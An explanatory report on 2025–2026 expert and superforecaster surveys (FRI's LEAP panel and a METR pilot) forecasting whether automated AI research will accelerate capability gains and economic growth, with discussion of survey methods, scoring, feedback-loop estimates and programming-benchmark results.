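# What expert panels forecast about automated AI research, capability gains and economic growth, 2025–2026

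## Who was asked and how to read the numbers

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) ask people who know the field, or who have a good record of prediction, for numerical forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and what effects will follow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) traces such surveys back to 2014. Most of them polled authors from machine-learning conferences, and the earliest asked questions too vague for the answers to be judged right or wrong later. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run a stricter survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI asks the same people a new set of questions roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years. Each round, called a wave, has its own questions and dates.

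LEAP and two related surveys cover a chain of events that public debate often treats as a single prediction. AI systems take over part of the work of developing AI, which speeds up research and brings new capabilities sooner. Firms and households then adopt the more capable systems, and the economy grows faster. Any of these steps can fail even if the others happen. Automated researchers may have to wait for chips, a regulator or cautious manager may block the use of a capable system, and people may use AI every day for tasks that add little to national output. A forecaster can therefore predict rapid capability gains and modest economic growth without contradiction, and a single number for "AI progress" would hide where forecasters disagree.

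### The panel

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. FRI wanted people whom a policymaker would be likely to consult, so it invited the most-cited AI researchers, researchers with top-rated papers at the leading conferences, economists who study technology, contributors to the largest models, and randomly selected research staff from 62 think tanks and think-tank programmes. Fifty-four of the economists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

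Only 57 of the 1,640 people on FRI's industry list and 96 of the 881 on its policy list completed a survey. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources, compared with 14% of invitees. FRI counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees.

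FRI corrects for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It adjusts the weight of each answer until the weighted panel matches the original invitation list on age, experience, gender, continent, education and the two affiliations just mentioned. It also gives each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight, so policy specialists, who make up 35% of the panel, count for 25%. The correction hardly changes the results, with a median shift of zero across all questions. That is reassuring about the traits FRI recorded, but raking cannot correct for unrecorded ones, such as a belief that the subject is overblown and the invitation not worth answering.

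Forecasts differed little by profession. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the four groups pair by pair on every question with a clear direction of progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists did not stand out as sceptical, nor laboratory staff as enthusiastic. With 70-odd people in most groups, the test could miss a moderate difference, but there is no strong reason to report the professions separately.

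Besides the experts, the respondents included 60 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of them ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran on geopolitical questions. Good Judgment Inc. added the others to its list of superforecasters after they did very well on its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. Superforecasters' accuracy in the IARPA tournament persisted over several years, so it was not luck. It is less certain that this accuracy carries over to AI, because in an earlier FRI study both superforecasters and subject experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on three standard tests.

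The third group, about 1,400 members of the US public, consists largely of people who had kept participating in earlier FRI projects. FRI weights their answers to match the US population on income, education, political party and other traits, but they are still unusually diligent compared with the public as a whole.

### The surveys

Not everyone answers every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) report, for instance, covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The waves also differ in how directly they address the chain from automated AI research to economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) built Wave 4 around the first link, as its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers to a question asked in Wave 1 and repeated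 nine months later in Wave 8. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports Wave 9, on catastrophes and crime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports Wave 10, on health and wealth.

The themes of Waves 5 to 7 are less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) lists its recent waves as robotics, the economic effects of AI, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development, but does not number them. If the list runs backwards from Wave 7 to Wave 4, security and geopolitics was Wave 5, which matches the order FRI announced at the launch. The order of the robotics and economic effects waves is less certain, because the launch plan put robotics first. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the publication date of Wave 5.

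The two surveys outside LEAP are an economic survey from 2025–26 and a 2025 pilot that FRI ran with METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities.

| Survey | When people answered | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with METR | 2025 | Automated AI research and the pace of progress |
| LEAP Wave 1 | June–August 2025 | Headline measures of AI progress |
| LEAP Wave 2 | 18 August–15 September 2025 | AI for science |
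| LEAP Wave 3 | Autumn 2025 (results 10 November) | Broad adoption of AI |
| LEAP Wave 4 | 20 November–20 December 2025 | AI research and development |
| LEAP Wave 5 | Winter 2025–26 (results 23 February) | Security and geopolitics (probably) |
| LEAP Wave 6 | Early 2026 | Economic effects of AI (probably) |
| LEAP Wave 7 | Early 2026, before 20 April | Robotics (probably) |
| LEAP Wave 8 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Long-term capabilities and impact |
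| LEAP Wave 9 | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Major risks |
| LEAP Wave 10 | 16 June–7 July 2026 | Benefits of AI |
| Economic survey | 2025–26 | Growth with and without rapid AI progress |

### What a respondent fills in

Each wave has five or six forecasting questions. For each question, FRI provides background, the rule it will use to settle the answer, and usually a historical value as a starting point. Respondents also explain their forecasts in writing, and FRI calls these explanations rationales. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

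Some questions ask for a probability. In Wave 9, for example, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For quantities, respondents usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. A respondent who answers 9, 18 and 28 for the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 thinks there is a 25% chance that the figure will be below 9%, a 50% chance that it will be below 18%, and a 25% chance that it will be above 28%. Forecasts of dates work the same way. Some questions ask respondents to divide 100% among several outcomes, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented that question, and FRI revised the text. A few questions ask for a single best estimate.

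FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. It measures accuracy with scoring rules that give forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Probability forecasts get a Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. A similar rule covers percentiles. For the 25th percentile, the penalty per point is three times as large when the forecast is above the outcome as when it is below, so a forecaster does best by giving the number she thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below.

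The prizes give forecasters a more immediate incentive on questions about the next year or two, because forecasts for 2040 won't be scored for a long time. Where good data won't exist, FRI plans to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value, so some of these forecasts are partly predictions of what other experts will say.

Several later waves include conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2031, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress. The median expert forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion, respectively. These forecasts don't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. The $24 billion gap is also not purely the effect of AI, because a world with rapid progress probably differs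 in other ways too, and respondents may have had those in mind.

A forecast can depend on how the forecaster reads the question's wording and rules. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, about a question on whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2027. Mayland looked up the rules of the institute that awards the prizes, found that it waits at least two years after a proof is published, and put the chance at 2%. The median expert had said 10%. Some of that gap may reflect the prize rules rather than different views about AI. FRI also dropped a Wave 3 question about AI tutoring in schools because respondents had read it in opposite ways.

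FRI reported from Wave 5 that superforecasters were the most "bullish" group on AI forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a test called ForecastBench was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the dispute, replied that many of those who gave an early date had also argued that the win would mean little. The human score dates from 2024, developers get many attempts at beating it, and a good share of the questions concern weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment is right, because the respondents' written reasons show that many of them meant the 2028 date only as a forecast about ForecastBench.

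### The median expert

Most LEAP results take the form "the median expert gives 18%". FRI gets that figure by taking the median of the experts' 50th-percentile forecasts, using the weights described above. The median doesn't show how much the experts disagree, so five equally weighted experts who answer 5, 9, 18, 30 and 60% have the same median as five who all answer 18%.

The real answers on work hours look much more like the first group. A quarter of the experts put their central guess for 2030 at 9% or lower, and another quarter put it at 30% or higher. The median expert also gives a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be 9% or lower. This second 9% is the median of all the experts' 25th percentiles and shows how unsure a typical expert is, whereas the first shows how far the experts differ from one another. The "median expert" need not be one person, because her 25th, 50th and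 75th percentiles may come from three different people.

Respondents saw a baseline of 2% of work hours, which FRI took from an early version of the study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. An 18% forecast is nine times the baseline respondents saw, but a little over four times the later midpoint. Nobody knows what they would have forecast had they seen 4.1%.

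For questions that divide 100% among outcomes, FRI reports the mean, hence the phrase "the average expert". Suppose three people split their 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 20/60/20 and 10/30/60. The medians are 20, 30 and 20, which add up to 70, while the means are 33.3, 36.7 and 30, which add up to 100. However, a few extreme answers shift a mean more than a median.

### Disagreement and uncertainty in one picture

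A median doesn't show the spread, so FRI builds what it calls a pooled distribution, which merges everyone's forecasts into one. For example, Ann thinks the figure will be either 5 or 15, with equal odds, and Ben thinks it will be either 20 or 40, also with equal odds. If each forecaster gets half the weight, the pool contains 5, 15, 20 and 40, each with a probability of one in four. Its mean is 20, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (225 + 25 + 0 + 400) / 4 = 162.5.

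That variance has two sources, uncertainty within each forecaster and disagreement between them. Ann's forecast has a variance of 25 and Ben's has a variance of 100, so the average variance within forecasters is 62.5. Their means, 10 and 30, are each 10 away from the overall mean of 20, so the variance between forecasters is 100. The two parts add up to the total of 162.5, by the law of total variance. Uncertainty therefore accounts for about 38% of the variance and disagreement for about 62%.

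If Ann instead says 5 or 40 and Ben says 15 or 20, the pool contains the same four numbers at the same odds, and a chart of it would look identical. But the variance within forecasters is now 156.25 and the variance between them is 6.25, so 96% of the total variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, nearly all of it Ann's.

Respondents give three percentiles, so FRI fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then mixes the curves. Murphy and colleagues find that, across all the questions in the first three waves that allowed the calculation, 49% of the variation comes from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from differences between people. If the experts agreed on the centre of each forecast, about half of the spread would remain.

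The split between each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement among experts varies with the question and the date. For work hours in 2030, individual uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variation, and the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. For the same question about 2025, individual uncertainty accounted for 65%, and the pooled distribution was about a quarter as wide. Both uncertainty and disagreement were greater for the later date, but disagreement grew proportionally more. For the share of 2027 new-drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement accounts for 59% of the variation.

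These shares are approximate, because variance depends heavily on extreme values and respondents gave no information about what lies below their 25th percentile or above their 75th. The fitted curve fills in those ranges, and a different family of curves would give a somewhat different split. The pool is also not the best single forecast to act on, because mixing forecasts that are each well calibrated produces one that is not. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median is quite accurate across many settings.

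## Would automated research triple the pace of AI progress?

Automated AI research matters to forecasters because better systems could do more of the research, which would bring still better systems sooner. In August 2025 METR judged that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends held. In some economic models, many years of progress would then fit into months, while sceptics expect less acceleration. METR and FRI ran their pilot survey to find out where informed forecasters disagree.

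### Eighteen forecasters

The pilot had 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. METR and FRI invited experts who had done technical AI research or had forecast AI progress. One of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. The other three presumably qualified through their forecasting experience. The superforecasters met the same standard as those in LEAP.

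METR acknowledges that the eight experts do not represent AI experts in general. All of them had some experience forecasting trends in AI, whereas LEAP invited people for their research or their jobs. People who forecast AI progress have probably thought about automated research for years, and people who find the idea far-fetched are less likely to take up such forecasting.

### What counts as a threefold acceleration

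AI progress has no natural unit, so METR and FRI measured it in effective compute. Suppose a developer releases a weak model and later a strong one. The growth in effective compute is how many times the weak model's compute a team would have needed to match the strong model using only the algorithms that existed when the weak one came out. The team gets about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger amount of compute. If the strong model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

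Respondents then estimated the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that pace, a year's worth of the earlier progress would take four months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Using fourfold growth for illustration, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year, or about 3 million times (12⁶) over six years. Tripling the pace would mean achieving the same growth in two years, which requires 1,728x (12³) a year. Because growth compounds, a rise from 12x to 36x a year would be only 1.4 times faster on this measure.

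The threshold depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates recent growth at about 10x a year, which would lower the threshold to 1,000x.

If training compute kept growing at 4x a year, tripling the pace of progress would require algorithms and training methods to improve 432-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about 5.5 times their earlier pace on a log scale. The last two-year period that can count covers 2027 and 2028, so if progress continued at the old pace through the first half of 2027, it would have to run at 3.7 times that pace for the remaining 18 months.

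It is also hard to decide when two models perform equally well. Earlier studies usually compared how accurately models predict text, but that misses gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to do things such as reason through a problem. METR and FRI instead imagined a panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value using benchmarks (standard tests) and other investigations. Respondents therefore had to forecast a judgement that nobody may ever make.

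### The forecasts and what would change them

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought a big speed-up in physical computing power was unlikely and that post-training was most likely to accelerate. This makes sense because a developer can change its training methods faster than it can build data centres, and METR notes that even the current rate of progress requires a pace of investment that may be unsustainable.

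Respondents then forecast the same event again under several assumptions about what AI could do by 2027.

| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some far more sceptical |

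Assuming that AI wins at month-long projects reduces the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raise their estimates. A person who gives 8% overall and 18% on that assumption cannot have thought the win more than about 44% likely, because 0.18 × 0.44 is already about 8%. The two medians may come from different people, so the 44% is only a guide, but it suggests that many superforecasters doubted AI would get that far by 2027. Their doubt was reasonable, since even in spring 2026 the median expert on LEAP did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks, at 80% success, until 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

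When the superforecasters assumed that AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects, they mostly agreed with the experts about the consequences. METR concludes that this evidence resolves most of the disagreement about acceleration. But even under that assumption, the median forecast in both groups is about a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress triples by the deadline.

The experts' own estimate barely changed, but a consensus that AI can replace researchers would raise it above 50%. They evidently see a large difference between winning at research projects and doing a researcher's whole job, which includes choosing the projects.

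The condition in the pilot was a score of 1.4 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR has compared AI agents with skilled engineers. That score is roughly the average of the best human scores. It is also close to the ceiling, since *AI 2025 Forecasts*, from the AI forecasting survey site AI Digest, estimates the highest average score achievable within a week at about 1.5 to 1.8. Many respondents still expected AI to reach 1.4 by 2027. One called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario", while another put the chance at 50% or more but expected developers to train for the test, even if unintentionally.

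Seeing a result they already expected can't change people's forecasts much. Suppose a forecaster thinks a top RE-Bench score is 90% likely and a threefold acceleration 20% likely. Even if she believes the acceleration is impossible without the score, seeing the score raises her forecast of acceleration only to 22% (0.20 / 0.90). If she had thought the score just 40% likely, seeing it could have raised her forecast to 50%. Respondents also doubted that RE-Bench's tasks cover what matters most. One thought that novelty and open-ended planning were important to speeding up AI research and that RE-Bench captured neither well.

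### Effects on society

METR and FRI also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration does not close this gap. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions, but the superforecasters started near zero. For example, if an assumption tripled everyone's probabilities, 0.5% would become 1.5% and 18% would become 54%, so the gap in percentage points would also triple.

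The experts and superforecasters disagreed on two points in their written rationales. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work, had arrived, and they predicted that AGI would change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI at all. They also doubted that AGI would cause such changes, because of technical and physical barriers and human intervention. Results on AI research tests have no bearing on this second disagreement, which is about how quickly new capabilities can change power stations, factories and governments. The superforecasters have the better case on energy. An 18% chance that the world's energy use will halve in a single year is surprisingly high for something that has never happened, and it needs a more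 detailed mechanism than the arrival of AGI.

### Weaknesses of the pilot

The experts' 20% is the median of eight answers, the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so it could move a long way if one or two people changed their minds. Even if the eight were a random sample of AI forecasters, a range with about a 93% chance of containing the true median would run from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest. METR calls some of the medians fragile and the results only suggestive because answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

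Some respondents also seem to have understood the definition differently, judging by their rationales, although METR worded it carefully. METR's own explanations vary too. The formal question compares future progress with 2018–2024, whereas METR's introduction describes a threefold acceleration as getting the past three years of improvement, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, in every single year. If progress sped up in 2024, as some measures suggest, the introduction's version is harder to satisfy. Any respondent who ignored the arithmetic and pictured AGI was answering a third question.

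The difference between 20% and 8% could easily disappear in a larger sample. The finding that superforecasters responded strongly to month-long projects and hardly at all to RE-Bench is more credible, because the written reasons explain it. METR wanted to explore why respondents disagreed before expanding the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute put the subject to its much larger panel in Wave 4 of LEAP.

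### What AI researchers say in interviews

In August and September 2025, around the time of the pilot, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They found seven participants by searching for papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits.

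Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. This figure is about danger and gives no probability, so it can't be compared with the pilot's 20%. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and later does research on its own. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews include technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

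Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI would easily produce many ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. This fits the pilot experts' view that AI could win at research projects and still be far from replacing researchers.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers attributed their view to first-hand experience of rapid progress, though participants at the companies also mentioned that believers tend to join them. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors. In LEAP, the professions differed little, but only 20 of its 76 industry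 members worked for one of the five large companies that FRI singled out, so a gap between the leading laboratories and everyone else could exist without showing up in that comparison.

The counts should be read with caution because the sample was not random and some participants came through a training programme for AI safety researchers. One author devised the interview categories alone, and Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions on several questions, including how severe they thought the risk was. The figures on secrecy are also inconsistent. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use, but in the results section, only half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly did.

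Two smaller studies dealt more directly with speed. Owen interviewed eight researchers about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI would be able to do them. The five researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* considered a scenario in which AI does all the research. They expected gains from better-designed experiments, fewer subtle bugs and quicker analysis, but also bottlenecks in computing power for large experiments, real-world data and the time experiments take to run. Small experiments take mostly programming time, which AI can save. But some algorithms work at a large scale and fail at a small one, or the reverse, so it is uncertain how far many small experiments can replace a few large ones.

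The AI Digest also runs a yearly forecasting survey. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, helped analyse the 2025 answers and treats them as a way to track a wider view of the future in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities.

### Has progress already sped up?

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 points a year afterward.

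Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such a change is real by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the early part of each record and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete) and a combined mathematics score. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also fitted well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

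The fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, though it also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models to compare against. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. Progress may have accelerated less on tasks that are hard to check.

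From Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a link between the index and training compute equivalent to about 15 points for every tenfold increase, and they assume that better algorithms count the same way. On that conversion, the illustrative growth rate of 12x a year would add about 16 points annually, and the pilot's threshold of 1,728x would add about 48. The measured 14 points are far below the threshold and look like ordinary progress at the illustrative rate. However, comparing the 14 or 15 points with the earlier 6 or 8 suggests that the pace roughly doubled. Neither calculation shows a tripling, but only the second suggests that anything unusual happened after 2024. The index can't show which is right, because the pilot's baseline begins in 2018 and Epoch advises caution with its estimates for years before 2023.

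Automated research is also unlikely to have caused the change. The reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when there was no clear evidence that AI tools made researchers more productive, so human researchers probably produced the speed-up by finding a better way to train models. Since then the index has risen in a straight line, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would make it curve upwards.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for an effect outside the AI companies' own tests by examining whether the rate of public discoveries rose around January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no dramatic change in optimisation, the search for more efficient ways to do a computation. Of the three, optimisation most resembles the work of improving AI, but the AI companies could be making such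 improvements without publishing them.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback loop, using a model in which more capable AI adds to research effort, which improves algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour or training compute. Such an acceleration could start too slowly to reach the pilot's threefold mark by 2029, and a huge increase in computing power could reach that mark without a self-sustaining loop.

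The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if that product is above 1. The first number is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, which gives 1. The second, the response of capabilities to better algorithms, is 6.5 when capability is measured as the exponential of Epoch's index. The third is the extra research effort that comes with more capable AI. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate the value that would bring the product to 1, which is 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. At that value, one more index point would raise research effort by about 15%.

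They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To meet the 15% threshold, productivity would have needed to rise more than ninefold.

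Even the 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overrate their own gains and labour is only one input to research. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times from AI tools around March 2026, which would be 2 to 4% per point if spread over the same 16 points. METR warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. The assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year comes from a study of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but Epoch's index also reflects post-training. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for the whole process, 3.5x and 10x a year. All else equal, 10x would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their own 9%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. However, OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used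 for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months suggests a higher threshold, because if research effort is growing faster than assumed, each unit of effort yields less. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore holds with workers' more modest estimates of their gains but could fail with the most generous assumptions. In a note on an earlier version of the work (METR, 2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

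An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, the total would only halve, and further progress would require improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate in easily checked work such as programming and mathematics than across the whole economy, in which case progress in AI research could speed up sharply while economic growth changed little.

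In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, partly because higher output paid for more research. The model stops describing a real economy at that point, but the simulation shows that growth depends heavily on whether automation is complete or, as it is today, partial.

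Ideally, a randomised trial would measure the missing number, which is how much research effort each gain in capability adds. METR's first trial of AI tools, with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, found that the tools slowed them down by about 20%. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but now considers its data unreliable, mainly because many more developers refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up smaller than the real one.

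## Forecasts for the companies that build AI

The METR pilot asked about effective compute, which is hard to measure. Wave 4 of LEAP, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, covered the same subject with figures that outsiders can look up. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results includes five questions, all about things that automated research would need or would probably change. None is about how much of the research AI already does, because outsiders would struggle to check that.

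| Measure | Place in the argument | Value before the survey | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | A skill useful in AI research | About 7% | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires with up to one year of experience, 15 top technology companies | AI replacing staff | 7% | Near 7% throughout, 7.8% in 2040 |
| Value per employee at top AI companies | Growth without extra staff | $14.2 million | $20 million in 2030, $32 million in 2040 |
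| Three companies of five or fewer people, each worth $10 billion | An extreme case of the same thing | – | End of 2032 |
| Hyperscale data-centre capacity worldwide | Supply of computing power | 36 GW (2024) | 92 GW by the end of 2030 |

### Hard programming problems

LiveCodeBench Pro tests whether an AI model can solve programming contest problems by writing programs that pass hidden tests. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs frequent contests, and from international competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). They captured each problem before anyone had published a solution, which reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answer, but only if its training data predate the contest.

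Each problem has a difficulty rating on Codeforces' contestant scale, and a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. The Hard tier contains problems rated above 3,000, which more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve. In June 2025, all 20 models in the main comparison by Zheng and colleagues scored 0% on this tier, while the best model solved 53.5% of the Medium tier. Models did well on problems that called for a standard technique but badly on those that required spotting something new.

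The Forecasting Research Institute regards skill at hard coding problems as a useful indicator of AI's potential to improve itself, but it is an indirect one. A contest problem has a complete specification, a known solution and unambiguous grading. A researcher has to decide what to work on, and the experiment that tests an idea may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. AI research also doesn't require this level of coding skill, since most human researchers presumably couldn't solve a Hard problem. A forecaster could therefore expect rapid automation despite low scores, or little automation despite high ones. Even RE-Bench, whose tasks are much closer to real research, barely changed the forecasts in METR's pilot.

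When respondents answered, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 Hard problems in the latest set, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026, or about two problems, and 33%, or five problems, by the end of 2030. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%, or nine problems, by 2030.

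OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December, nine days before the survey closed, but FRI learned of the model's benchmark score only afterwards. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems from the third quarter of 2025. FRI will settle the question at 33% or more, even if models do worse on later problem sets. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore less than half the eventual answer, and any expert whose central forecast for 2030 was below 33%, possibly up to half the panel, has already guessed too low.

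Five out of 15 is weak evidence of how good GPT-5.2 is. If each problem is an independent draw, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62% could plausibly get that score. The improvement over earlier models is also uncertain. If GPT-5.2 and one of its predecessors were equally good and solved six problems between them in 30 attempts, GPT-5.2 would have solved five or six of them about 8% of the time. Luck also raises the answer to FRI's question, because that answer depends on the best score. If ten models each had an independent 14% chance of solving each problem, there would be a 39% chance that at least one solved five or more.

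The best score is much lower on an older set of problems, from the first quarter of 2025. Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 5.9% on what appear to be the Hard problems, apparently from GPT-5.2. That is one problem in 17. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a small AI model, supports that count, because it puts the whole set at 166 problems and Wizwand's top scores fit 89 easy, 60 medium and 17 hard ones. Across the two sets, GPT-5.2 would have solved 6 of 32 Hard problems, or 19%, much closer to what the median expert had forecast for 2026.

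The reader who commented on FRI's summary made a different objection, that the four earlier models had solved different problems, three in all, so GPT-5.2 raised the total solved by any AI only from three to five. This is a fair reason not to read the rise from 7% to 33% as a fivefold gain in what AI can do. But one model that solves all five is still a real advance, because a user doesn't know beforehand which of four models will solve a given problem.

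### Newer scores

Later results don't show clearly how far the Hard score has risen, because developers report the benchmark differently. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports only the easy and medium problems. Meta tests its models on problems from April to June 2025, which are now old enough to have entered training data. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, September 2026) reports one score per model across all difficulties, the highest being 83.8% for GLM-5.2. If the mix of problems was like that of early 2025, a model could reach 90% without solving any Hard ones.

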